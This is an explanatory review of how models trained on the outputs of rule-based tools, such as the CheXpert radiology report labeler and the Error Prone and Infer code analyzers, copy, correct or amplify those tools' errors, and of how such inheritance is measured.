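# Do models trained on the outputs of rule-based tools inherit the tools' blind spots?

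## Rule-based tools as teachers, and how inherited errors are measured

A rule-based tool is a program that follows rules people wrote by hand. Programmers use such tools to check and translate code, hospitals use them to extract diagnoses from written reports, and mathematicians use them to solve equations. Machine learning researchers also use them to create training data. They run a tool on many inputs, then train a model on the pairs of inputs and outputs. This costs far less than paying experts to label the same inputs, so these datasets can be very large.

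A rule-based tool's outputs also contain its mistakes. A hand-written rule fails the same way on every input of the same kind, so its mistakes affect whole classes of inputs. A class on which the tool is regularly wrong or gives no output is a blind spot. A model trained on the tool's outputs may copy the blind spot, correct it or make it worse.

Ruff, a linter (a program that checks source code for likely mistakes) for Python, misses calls that pass an integer to a function expecting a string, according to the *FAQ* from Astral, the company that makes it. If someone runs Ruff over a million Python functions and trains a model on the results to predict which functions contain a problem, a function whose only fault is such a call will be labeled clean. The model may learn to treat these calls as harmless, or it may still flag them because the code it trained on earlier contained many type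 errors. Only an experiment can show which happens.

A tool's blind spots depend on its settings as well as its rules. In July 2026 Astral raised the number of rules that Ruff applies by default from 59 to 413, out of 968. Datasets built with the old defaults miss hundreds of kinds of problems that Ruff could already detect.

### The tools and the training

A linter reads source code without running it and reports lines that match patterns of bad style or likely error. An autofixer also rewrites those lines. Ruff does both. Its developer, Astral, labels its fixes "safe" or "unsafe" but acknowledges that even a safe fix can break a program.

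A static analyzer is any program that looks for faults in code without running it, and some analyze code more deeply than others. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three that look for security flaws. Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree and runs checks on the tree. Semgrep matches patterns written in the syntax of the code itself. CodeQL loads the program into a database and follows data from function to function. Pattern rules cannot detect a missing permission check because there is no offending line to match.

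A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can execute, and rejects programs that break the language's rules. A solver takes a formally stated problem, such as an integral or a set of logical constraints, and searches for an answer until it finds one or runs out of time.

In supervised training, a model receives an input x and a target, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the target more probable. When a tool t (the teacher) supplies the targets, training looks for the model f (the student) with the lowest average loss L(f(x), t(x)). This loss doesn't include the correct answer y(x), so reproducing a wrong label lowers it just as reproducing a right one does.

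Labels that contain errors can still be useful for training. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024) compared models trained on automatically labeled vulnerabilities, including false positives, with models trained on human-labeled ones. The models trained on automatic labels performed as well or better when human labels were scarce, but human labels tended to give better results when the two sets were of similar size. Combining the two gave the best results. People therefore have good reason to keep training on tool outputs, which makes it worth finding out what happens to the errors in them.

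### Four roles of a tool in training

A rule-based tool teaches a model most directly when its output supplies the training labels. In *Neural Bug Finding*, Habib and Pradel (2019) ran Error Prone, Google's bug detector for Java, on 112 open-source projects and trained neural networks to predict its warnings. Code containing a bug that Error Prone missed was therefore labeled clean, and code that triggered a false alarm was labeled buggy.

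A tool can also make the input. It damages working code, for example by deleting a bracket or swapping an operator, and the student model trains to restore the original. The target is correct because it is the original code, but the student trains only on errors that the tool's rules can produce. Checking for wrong labels won't reveal this blind spot, since every example may be correct.

A tool used as a filter determines which examples stay in the data. If 100 of 1,000 generated programs have a fault that the tool detects and another 100 have a fault that it misses, filtering leaves 900 programs and raises the share with undetected faults from 10% to 11%. False alarms also do damage, because they remove good programs of a particular style and leave the student with few examples of it.

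Finally, the tool can score a model's output, and the score can be used as a reward or to choose between candidates. Bad output that falls in the tool's blind spot then gets a top score. Code that does not parse is an extreme case, since an analyzer reports nothing on it. Lunghi and colleagues had to discard such candidates explicitly when they reran one published method. They also reran PromSec, a system that trains a network to rewrite code so that Bandit reports fewer types of weakness. With the smallest of their three language models, on 73 Python tasks, the share of programs that the analyzer flagged fell from 74% to about 40%, but the share that worked also fell, from 73% to 1.4%.

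### Wrong outputs and silence

A tool can fail on an input by producing a wrong output or by giving no answer, which is a coverage gap. Coverage gaps occur when no rule applies or the tool runs out of time.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formally defines a teacher that maps each input either to a label or to ∅, meaning "no label". This splits all inputs into a covered set S and an uncovered set T. In the paper's example, the teacher judges whether a text is favorable using two rules. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A review that complains of horrible traffic on the way to a wonderful film is wrongly labeled negative. A review with neither word falls in the uncovered set T.

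Lang and colleagues call it pseudolabel correction when a student is right on an input that the tool labeled wrongly, and coverage expansion when the student is right on an input that the tool left unlabeled. They also stress that rule-made errors are systematic rather than random. The tool gives the same text the same wrong label every time, so running it again, or on more texts of the same kind, does not average the error out.

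When a tool produces no output for an input, whoever builds the dataset must decide how to treat that input. Lang and colleagues drop such inputs from training, so the student's behavior on them depends on how it generalizes from the inputs the tool does cover. Habib and Pradel instead treat warnings "and their absence" as the ground truth. A missing warning becomes a negative label, which is wrong whenever the tool has missed a real problem.

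The number of wrong labels that a bug detector's misses create depends on how the builder frames the task. Habib and Pradel cite an earlier study of almost 600 real bugs in which current bug detectors missed over 95%. If code were labeled only "buggy" or "clean", nearly all of those bugs would enter the training data as clean. Their own setup is less exposed to this problem because they trained a separate network for each kind of warning, so code with some other kind of bug is correctly labeled as not having the one that network looks for. They also picked an analyzer with a false alarm rate below 10%, which limits false alarms but doesn't reduce misses.

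### Measuring inheritance

Measuring inheritance requires reference labels, which are answers obtained independently of the tool, either from experts or from an exact check. With these labels, three quantities are useful.

- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the student gives the same output as the tool.
- The inheritance rate looks only at inputs on which the tool fails, and is the share of them on which the student fails in the same way.
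- Amplification means that the student fails on more inputs of a given kind than the tool does.

An invented example shows how they differ. Of 1,000 methods (short units of code), 100 contain a bug. The tool misses 40 of the bugs and raises 20 false alarms on clean methods. A student model trains on the tool's reports from other code and then checks the same 1,000 methods for bugs.

| | Tool's errors | Student copies | Student corrects | Student adds | Student's errors | Inheritance rate |
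|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bugs | 40 | 34 | 6 | 10 | 44 | 85% |
| False alarms | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 75% |
| Total | 60 | 49 | 11 | 35 | 84 | 82% |

The student corrects 11 of the tool's errors but is still worse at finding bugs, with 84 errors against the tool's 60. Both rows show amplification, which is slight for missed bugs and a doubling for false alarms. Reporting only the corrections would make the student look like an improvement, and reporting only the inheritance rate would leave out the 35 errors that the student did not get from the tool's mistakes on these methods.

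Fidelity, the share of methods on which student and tool agree, is 95.4%. They disagree on 46 methods, but fidelity doesn't distinguish the 11 where the student corrected the tool from the 35 where it made a new mistake. Research on distillation (training one model to imitate another) ran into the same problem with neural teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separated fidelity, measured as agreement on the top answer, from accuracy, and pointed out that a student matching its teacher perfectly could never outperform it, so every correction lowers fidelity. In later image experiments, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still found agreement below 100% in every case. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and student performance.

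When there are only two possible labels, a student that mislabels an example the tool also mislabeled has given the same wrong label. Longer outputs can be wrong in many ways, so the test must check whether the student repeated the teacher's specific error. In *Verifying Visual Claims Step by Step for On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a conventionally distilled student on image questions where they had verified an error by its teacher, which was a neural model rather than a rule-based tool. The student repeated the teacher's false claim in 7.2% of its responses, was wrong in some other way in 41.9%, and was correct in 50.9%. Counting every wrong answer as inherited would have put the rate at 49%. However, the researchers detected repeats by matching words, so they may have counted some paraphrased copies as other errors.

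### Why a tool-labeled test set cannot reveal inheritance

Testing the student on held-out output from the tool avoids the expense of reference labels, but it measures the student's fidelity to the tool, even if the results are reported under another name.

In the invented example, the student's true accuracy is 91.6%, but the tool-labeled test puts it at 95.4%. The gap is wider for recall, the share of bugs that the student flags, which is 56% in fact and 81% by the tool's labels. The student makes 84 errors, of which 49 are copied from the tool and 35 are new. The tool-labeled test misses the 49 copied errors because the student and the test label agree on those methods. It counts the 35 new errors, and it also marks the student wrong on the 11 methods where the student corrected the tool, for a total of 46.

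The problem is worse when the test compares students, because it can rank them wrongly. A student that reproduced all 60 of the tool's errors and made no others would score 100%, while one that was right about every method would score 94% and rank below the mediocre student in the table. Testing on fresh code doesn't help if the same tool labels it. Habib and Pradel validated their networks on held-out code with Error Prone's labels. This was reasonable for measuring how well a network can imitate an analyzer, which was their goal, but it cannot show whether the network shares the analyzer's misses.

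The distortion in real experiments can be large. Lunghi and colleagues fed analyzer alerts to language models during or after code generation, without training the models on the alerts, and scored the resulting programs in two ways. They tested four methods on three models against an unguided baseline, using a benchmark built to trigger analyzers. The share of working programs with no analyzer alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When an independent judge assessed security instead, only 2 of the 12 gains were significant. The judge was a language model that agreed with each of two human experts on a little under three quarters of the programs. The experts agreed with each other on only 66%, so noise in the judge's verdicts may be hiding some real gains, but it is unlikely to be hiding ten. On another benchmark, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6%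 of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a test set built from those flags would have counted the rest as safe.

Medical imaging offers a cleaner example, though the labeler is a neural model rather than a rule-based tool. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) had a model outline vertebrae and discs on 76 neck scans, then scored the same outlines against two sets of labels. The model scored 0.897 against expert labels and 0.973 against labels from a second model trained on some of the same data, where 1 is perfect overlap. The difference reflects agreement between two similar models.

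### Separating inheritance from shared difficulty

Even with reference labels, it can be unclear whether a student inherited an error from the tool, since both may fail on an input simply because it is hard. Stanton and colleagues illustrate how accuracy alone can affect agreement with three independently trained models, whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. Their control is to train another student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher.

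The same remedy works for errors. Suppose a control student, trained on expert labels, misses 30 of the 40 bugs that the tool missed. Then the 85% inheritance rate mostly reflects how hard the bugs are, and the tool's labels explain only about four of the student's 34 misses. If the control misses only 5, the tool's labels explain most of them. Without such a control, an inheritance rate is an upper bound on the share of the tool's missed bugs that the student misses because of the tool's labels.

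Deliberately planting an error in the teacher rules out task difficulty as the reason a student makes the same error. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, modified language models so that they ended a list one item too early in 19 to 22% of their outputs. Before training, the student models had made this error in at most one of 808 samples. Fine-tuning them on text from these teachers raised their error rate by 19 to 23 percentage points, roughly matching the teachers' rate. Difficulty cannot explain the increase, because the students could already do the task. The equivalent experiment for a rule-based tool takes little effort. Researchers could switch off one rule, train one student on reports produced with the rule and another on reports produced without it, and compare the two on the inputs that the rule covers.

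## A radiology report labeler and the models trained on it

Researchers who train models to find disease in chest X-rays need labels for every image. Hospitals keep a radiologist's written report with each X-ray, and a group at Stanford wrote a rule-based program, the CheXpert labeler, to turn these reports into labels. In 2020, two teams trained neural networks to imitate the labeler. Both teams scored their networks and the labeler against the same clinicians' labels, so we can partly see which of the labeler's errors the networks kept and which they corrected.

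### How the labeler works

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a rule-based program that reads radiology reports to label 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The program covers 14 categories: 12 medical conditions, support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, and "no finding". It marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank.

The labeler first searches the report's closing summary for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then checks each mention against rules based on the sentence's grammatical structure. One set of uncertainty rules runs first, then the negation rules, then more uncertainty rules. Without the first set, the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would trigger a negation rule. If no rule matches, the mention counts as positive. Finally, the labeler combines the mentions in each category. One positive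 mention makes the category positive, an uncertain mention outranks a negative one, and a category with no mentions stays blank.

This design fails in two predictable ways. If a radiologist describes a finding with a phrase that isn't on the list, the labeler outputs "blank". Both 2020 teams trained their student models to predict "blank" like any other label, so these missed findings became wrong training targets. If the phrase is on the list but the radiologist negates or hedges it in a way the rules don't cover, the labeler outputs a false positive.

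On 1,000 Stanford reports, the labeler's average F1 was 0.948 for detecting mentions, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty. (F1 combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, with recall, the share of true labels that are found, and 1 is perfect.) It did worse on reports from a Boston hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist label 687 of these by hand for *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The labeler still found 98% of the mentions of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). But it recognized none of the 8 cases in which a report ruled out a fracture, none of the 5 negated mentions of support devices and none of the 14 uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

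### CheXpert++, a near-perfect copy

In *Chexpert++*, McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020) wanted a faster version of the labeler that also output probabilities. They started with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and used a version adapted to clinical notes. They trained it on the labeler's outputs for 602,855 sentences from the Boston reports. On 29,166 sentences that were not in the training data, the model's labels matched the labeler's 99.81% of the time.

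The team then showed a clinician up to 46 disagreements per category, 528 in all, without revealing which program had produced which label. The clinician preferred the student's label in 59% of cases and the labeler's in 28%, and judged both wrong in 13%. The two programs disagreed on only 0.19% of labels, however. If the sample is representative, the student improved about 0.11% of all labels and worsened about 0.05%, a net gain of around 6 labels in 10,000. This estimate also relies on the judgment of one person, who was a co-author of the paper.

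The gain was also small on a harder test. McDermott and colleagues picked 540 sentences so that rare labels appeared as often as common ones, and two clinicians labeled them independently. Judged by the senior clinician's labels, the tool was right on 71.6% of the sentences and the student on 72.0%. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 78.2%, so some of the apparent errors are matters of opinion. Even allowing for that, the student made up almost none of the tool's shortfall.

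### What T-auto corrected, copied and added

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran a more detailed comparison in *CheXbert*. They used 190,460 Stanford reports labeled by CheXpert, holding back 15% for development and training a BERT model on the rest. They called this model T-auto because it was trained only on automatic labels, and tested it on the 687 expert-labeled reports from Boston.

On the held-back Stanford reports, T-auto reached an F1 of 0.977 against the tool's own labels. On the Boston reports, it scored 0.755 against a radiologist's labels, and the tool scored 0.743. The change of hospital explains part of the drop, since a model trained only on expert labels also fell, from 0.848 on Stanford reports to 0.705 on Boston ones. But the tool's similar score on the Boston reports suggests that most of T-auto's shortfall has the same source as the tool's.

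T-auto's lead of 0.012 is well within the margin of error, and a simple count shows almost no difference. The 687 reports have 14 labels each, or 9,618 in total, and T-auto got 8 more right than the tool did. It got 16 more uncertain labels and 14 more negative ones right, the same number of blanks, and 22 fewer positives, which mark a condition as present. F1 shows a larger gain than the count because it gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

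Smit and colleagues report only these net differences, so nobody can calculate an inheritance rate from them. A net gain of 8 could mean 8 corrections and no new errors, or hundreds of corrections and almost as many new errors. Their examples do show what kinds of errors were corrected and what kinds were new.

| Phrase in the report | Category | Correct label | Tool | T-auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
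| **Corrected by the student** | | | | |
| "cariomegaly" (misspelled) | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Blank | Positive |
| "cannot be entirely excluded" | Consolidation | Uncertain | Positive | Uncertain |
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | Fracture | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| **Copied from the tool** | | | | |
| "Heart is mildly enlarged" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Blank | Blank |
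| "Interval removal of PICC lines" | Support devices | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| "Right jugular introducer" | Support devices | Positive | Blank | Blank |
| **New in the student** | | | | |
| "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" | Edema | Positive | Positive | Uncertain |
| "mild cardiomegaly" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Positive | Uncertain |

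The corrected phrases are close variants of wording that the labeler handles well. The labeler has a rule for "cannot exclude", so T-auto was trained on correct labels for that phrase and could generalize from them to "cannot be entirely excluded". This is called pseudolabel correction, and Lang and colleagues give a formal theory of it.

For the errors the student copied, there was no such similar case that the labeler got right. The labeler's list includes "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone, and it doesn't include "jugular introducer". The labeler also has no rule for removal. If reports of removed PICC lines, a type of long catheter, are repeatedly labeled positive, the student gets no training signal that "removal" matters.

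T-auto's new errors look like the same generalization taken too far. It seems to have learned a broad notion of hedging and applied it to "and/or" and "mild". That would fit the counts, which show that it gained uncertain labels and lost positive ones. But Smit and colleagues call their explanations speculative, and they picked the examples by hand. Their examples of copied errors include only ones that a later version of the model got right, so they leave out errors that survived every round of training.

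### Repairing the student with expert labels

That later version is CheXbert. Smit and colleagues took models already trained on the tool's labels and fine-tuned them on Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled. They had 1,000 of these reports and used three quarters for training and the rest for development. For the final model, they also started from a version of BERT trained on medical text and doubled the expert-labeled set by machine-translating each report into German and back, which yields a paraphrase with the same labels.

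| Labeler | Training labels | F1 on the Boston reports |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeler | None (rules) | 0.743 |
| T-rad | Expert only | 0.705 |
| T-auto | Tool only | 0.755 |
| T-hybrid | Tool, then expert | 0.775 |
| Best model without tool labels (medical BERT, paraphrases) | Expert only | 0.770 |
| CheXbert (medical BERT, paraphrases) | Tool, then expert | 0.798 |
| Second radiologist | | 0.805 |

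A second radiologist scored 0.805 against the first, so T-auto could realistically have improved by about 0.05, and CheXbert achieved most of that improvement. CheXbert got 131 more labels right than the tool, while T-auto got 8 more. Of CheXbert's 131, 46 were uncertain labels and 45 were negatives, which are the rules' weak points. Its largest gains in F1 were for pneumonia (0.151) and fracture (0.120). CheXbert scored slightly below the tool on lung lesions and lung opacity, though not significantly.

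CheXbert, a network of the same size as T-auto, labels "interval removal of PICC lines" correctly after training on some expert labels, so the phrase was not too hard for a network of that size. T-auto most likely failed because of the labels it was trained on. CheXbert's medical pretraining may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels.

The tool's labels were still worth having. Without them, the best model reached 0.770 instead of 0.798.

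McDermott and colleagues tried a quicker fix. The rule-based labeler doesn't output a confidence score but the student model does, so they selected the 100 sentences per category on which the student was least certain and had the senior clinician relabel them, which took about three hours. Removing duplicates left 1,086 sentences. One more pass of training on these raised the student's accuracy on the 540 test sentences from 72.0% to 79.1%. However, the same clinician had labeled both the new training sentences and the test sentences, and the improvement was much smaller when measured against the other clinician's labels, so some of the gain probably comes from the student learning one person's labeling habits.

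### From report labels to image models

The labeler was built mainly to supply labels for image models, which are not given the report text. If the labeler misses the word "removal", the image model is trained on an X-ray that shows no catheter but is labeled as having one. Without the text, the model cannot learn the faulty rule. If the mislabeled images have nothing visible in common, the errors act like random noise and training can average them out. Errors that correlate with something visible in the image are more dangerous, because the model can learn them.

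Irvin and colleagues tested their image model on 500 X-ray studies against the majority vote of five radiologists who looked at the images. They also estimated the quality of the report labels the model had learned from, counting every uncertain label as wrong for a lower estimate and as right for an upper one. The model often did better than these labels. It beat the lower estimate on all five conditions tested, and matched or beat the upper estimate on every condition except atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

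However, the labels describe reports and the radiologists judged images, so a mismatch isn't always a labeler error. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared a radiologist's labels for the report summaries with the image labels for the same 500 studies. Average F1 was only 0.47 to 0.56, depending on how they treated uncertain labels. The rule-based labeler scored 0.54 against the image labels, so even a labeler that read reports perfectly would have disagreed with them about as much. In 101 studies, for example, the heart looked enlarged but the report label was negative. Radiologists in intensive care, who see repeated X-rays of the same patient, often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed.

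The same researchers built a labeler, also called VisualCheXbert, to narrow this gap. They trained an image model on the CheXpert labeler's outputs, then trained BERT to predict from a report what the image model would find in the X-ray. Finally, they adjusted the predictions using the radiologists' image labels. Average F1 rose to 0.68. Most of that improvement may come from the expert labels, because adjusting the rule-based labeler's output directly in a similar way raised its score from 0.54 to 0.65.

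In a second paper that year, *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of image model on labels from each of the three labelers. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Weighted by how common each condition was, the best AUROC was 0.83 with CheXpert labels, 0.83 with CheXbert labels and 0.87 with VisualCheXbert labels. CheXbert's improvements in reading report text made no measurable difference to the image models. VisualCheXbert's labels did improve them, but its last step used the same 500 studies on which the team scored the image models, which may have inflated its result.

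Enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the central part of the chest, including the heart. Image models trained on CheXpert labels scored 0.69 on this condition when "uncertain" labels counted as negative, but 0.30 when they counted as positive. The second model did much worse than chance, so it tended to rank X-rays without the condition above X-rays with it.

The choice mattered so much because the training set had more uncertain labels for this condition (10,148) than positive ones (9,020). The reversal probably happened because a report that mentions an enlarged heart often doesn't name the broader condition, so the labeler leaves that condition's label blank and training treats it as absent. Many of the clearest cases would then carry a negative label, and an enlarged heart is easy to see in an X-ray.

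### What has replaced the rule-based labelers

Image models are still usually trained on labels extracted from reports, according to *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026). For the study, radiologists labeled 650 X-rays from Cambridge and, separately, the matching reports. Switching from one set of labels to the other changed which models ranked best, even though radiologists had produced both.

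Some of the older public labels are still poor. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists rechecked 120 images from the Boston dataset, and at least one disputed the label on 71. In most of those cases the original report supported the radiologist, which suggests that the error came from the text labeling. The sample was small and deliberately balanced across conditions, so the 71 in 120 figure can't be applied to the whole dataset.

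By 2024, large language models could label reports more accurately than the rules, without any training on tool outputs. In *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.86 on 100 expert-labeled reports with instructions alone, while NegBio, an older rule-based labeler, scored 0.63.

They also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, on NegBio's labels, alongside a second task. Its behavior changed with the amount of training:

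| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama after 3,000 NegBio-labeled reports | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama after 4,500 NegBio-labeled reports | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| NegBio | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

At first the student model learned the task and outperformed NegBio. With more training it marked conditions less readily and missed more of them, as NegBio does. Wei and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to NegBio's labels. The exact figures are rough because there were only 100 test reports, but the change is in the direction we would expect if the model were inheriting NegBio's blind spots. It also suggests that stopping training early can preserve some of what a model learned before it was trained on a tool's labels.

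Researchers have since moved toward using language models as labelers. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024), in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets*, prompted a language model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Its F1 was 3.6 percentage points above that of competing labelers, and image models trained on its labels scored 1.1 AUROC points above the best alternative. The new labeler still draws on the old tool, because the team based the synonyms in its prompts on the CheXpert labeler's rules.

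Other researchers still trained a student model on a teacher's labels, but used a large language model as the teacher instead of a rule-based tool. *PromptRad* (2026) describes one such system, CheX-GPT, in which GPT-4 labels 50,000 reports and a BERT model learns from those labels. For *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), researchers built a similar labeler and extended it from 13 categories to 76. With a rule-based labeler, that would have required writing many new rules.

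In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in turn trained small language models on CheXbert's labels for about 22,000 Boston reports, aiming for models that could also quote the evidence for each label. On 685 of the 687 Boston test reports, their largest model scored 84.2 out of 100 for detecting conditions, below CheXbert's 88.1. On 200 reports from another institution, it scored 84.6 against CheXbert's 82.6. It had only tied with CheXbert on those 200 reports before a final stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded agreement with CheXbert's labels. Yu and colleagues warn that their model inherits CheXbert's errors, but we can't tell from overall scores how many it inherits, or whether any came from the original rules.

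Language models can also check existing labels. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026), GPT-5.4 relabeled 24,434 reports from a public dataset of chest CT scans. Its labels matched 96.4% of the 439,812 existing ones, which left roughly 16,000 disagreements for radiologists to settle. Reviewing only the disagreements greatly reduces the experts' work, but it will miss any error that the language model shares with the original labeler.

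## Bug detectors trained on the warnings of static analyzers

A static analyzer's warnings are harder to check than the radiology labeler's output, which clinicians could judge by reading the reports. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program, so a team that trains a network to imitate an analyzer usually has no independent labels to score either one against. The first large study of such networks, on Java code, tested them only against the analyzer's own warnings. Later work on C code also tested against vulnerabilities that people had found and reported, which partly shows what the networks learned from the analyzer.

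### Imitating Error Prone

Habib and Pradel trained one network for each of the 20 most common Error Prone warnings that concern a method or an expression. Of the 280,651 examples, 268,304 were warnings about a missing @Override annotation, which marks a Java method that replaces one from a parent class. The rarest warning, about a branch of a switch statement that continues into the next branch, had 45 examples.

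Each network received only the first 50 tokens of a method, where a token is a word or symbol such as "if", a bracket or a variable name. A placeholder replaced any token outside the 1,000 most frequent. Habib and Pradel labeled methods with the relevant warning as buggy and all others as clean. They also labeled a method clean if its warning pointed to a line beyond the 50th token, because the network did not receive that line. The clean group therefore included methods with bugs that Error Prone had missed or had found beyond the 50th token.

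The detectors were trained on 80% of the methods and tested on the other 20%. When the data had the same proportion of buggy methods as real code, median precision was 70.6% and median recall was 31.3%. Both figures measure agreement with Error Prone's warnings. When half the methods in both the training and test data were buggy, both medians rose above 90%.

| Warning | Buggy examples | Precision / recall, realistic proportions | Precision / recall, balanced data |
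|---|---|---|---|
| Double-checked locking | 204 | 95.8% / 83.4% | 98.3% / 95.5% |
| Outdated way of creating number objects | 3,769 | 93.6% / 92.0% | 95.5% / 94.3% |
| Missing @Override | 268,304 | 79.8% / 75.0% | 82.3% / 84.3% |
| Confusing operator precedence | 362 | 70.1% / 20.3% | 89.9% / 88.7% |
| "equals" without "hashCode" | 590 | 39.7% / 5.9% | 98.4% / 100% |
| Missing cases in a switch | 53 | 0% / 0% | 82.0% / 94.6% |
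| Median of all 20 | | 70.6% / 31.3% | 91.1% / 94.1% |

The "equals" warning shows why balanced data makes a network look more accurate than it is. A Java class that defines its own "equals" method should also define "hashCode", and Error Prone warns when "hashCode" is missing. The network trained on balanced data flagged every method that began with the usual first line of "equals". Few of the 590 randomly chosen clean methods began that way, so this shortcut looked almost perfect.

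Habib and Pradel then trained on balanced data and tested on realistic proportions. Recall stayed at 99.5%, but precision fell to 8.2%. The test set had about 118 buggy methods and 134,700 clean ones, so that means roughly 1,300 false alarms, or 1% of the clean methods. At the same rate, a balanced test set with 118 clean methods would produce about one false alarm. Fidelity would be about 99% on both test sets, even though more than nine in ten of the student's warnings were wrong on the realistic one.

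### Patterns learned in place of the rules

Habib and Pradel also manually examined at least ten test methods for each warning. They found that the networks had mostly learned words and sequences that often accompany a warning, rather than the conditions that Error Prone checks.

Double-checked locking is a way to create an object only once in a program with several threads. The code checks whether the object exists, takes a lock, and checks again. This is safe only if the field that holds the object is declared "volatile", which makes changes visible to other threads. That declaration is outside the method, so it was not in the network's input. The network still scored well because the correct version almost never occurred in the data, so it could flag every instance of the pattern and rarely be wrong. A programmer who wrote the pattern correctly would probably get a false alarm from the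 network but not from Error Prone.

Another warning concerns code that relies on a computer's default text encoding. Calling "getBytes" on a string often triggers it, and the network learned to treat the word "getBytes" as a sign of a bug, so it also flagged a call to a "getBytes" method in an unrelated class. The network for missing @Override annotations also relied on familiar names. Methods called "toString" appeared among its buggy examples 44,789 times, and methods called "run" 21,767 times.

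These false alarms are new errors, since Error Prone's rules distinguish the cases that the networks confused. But the same loose matching might sometimes help. The radiology model T-auto correctly handled phrases that resembled ones the CheXpert rules covered, and a bug-finding network might likewise flag a real bug that one of Error Prone's rules narrowly misses.

The experiment could not detect this because the test labels also came from Error Prone. Habib and Pradel did the manual inspection to explain the networks' behavior, and they didn't count the bugs that Error Prone had missed. They expected the networks to be "unlikely to outperform the static analyzers they learn from", but this was an assumption of the study, not a result.

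### D2A: using bug fixes to filter warnings

False alarms are a bigger problem with some analyzers than with Error Prone. Eight developers at IBM reviewed 166 security-related warnings that Infer, Facebook's static analyzer, raised on the encryption library OpenSSL, and confirmed only 13 (7.8%). *D2A* (Zheng, Pujar and colleagues, 2021) reported this review and proposed using a project's history to find the warnings most likely to be real.

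The pipeline first selects commits (saved code changes) whose messages suggest that they fix bugs. It then runs Infer on the code before and after each commit. If a warning disappears, the commit may have fixed a real bug. The pipeline doesn't count the warning as a fixed bug if it returns in a later version, or if the commit changed none of the code that Infer listed as leading to the bug. Warnings that disappear and pass both checks become positive examples, and Infer's other warnings become negative ones.

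Zheng and colleagues processed 11,846 version pairs from six C projects. Infer raised about 349 million warnings, many of them repeats. The pipeline merged the repeats and produced 18,653 positive examples and 1,276,970 negative ones.

This method can filter out Infer's false alarms, but it cannot find the bugs that Infer misses, because every positive example starts as an Infer warning.

### How many of the labels are correct

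The filter left many false alarms in the data. Zheng and colleagues checked 41 positive examples and confirmed 17, and they agreed with 13 of 16 negative ones. They report that the filter raised label accuracy from 7.8% to 53%. The 7.8% is the share of real bugs among raw OpenSSL warnings, whereas the 53% also counts correct negatives. A fairer baseline is 35%, the accuracy of treating every warning in the same 57 examples as real.

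Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found a lower figure in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*. Two of them read 70 random positive examples and judged only 28.6% of the labels correct, even though they counted ambiguous cases as correct and required only that the code be relevant to the reported problem, not that an attacker could exploit it.

Both the analyzer and the commit selection contributed to the errors. Most of the warnings were false alarms, and over 97% of the warnings in D2A came from Infer's least reliable category. The commit selector also made mistakes with words such as "memory", which can appear in commit messages that aren't about unsafe memory use. The same reviewers judged 54% of labels correct in Big-Vul, a dataset built from public vulnerability reports, and 80% in Devign, whose creators had checked the commits by hand.

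In another audit, reported in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Triet Le and Ali Babar examined 68 D2A commits from OpenSSL and 68 from the video library FFmpeg, leaving out any that public reports already listed as security fixes. They found clear evidence of a security fix in 32% of the OpenSSL commits and 63% of the FFmpeg ones. The others included code cleanups, new features and fixes for bugs unrelated to security.

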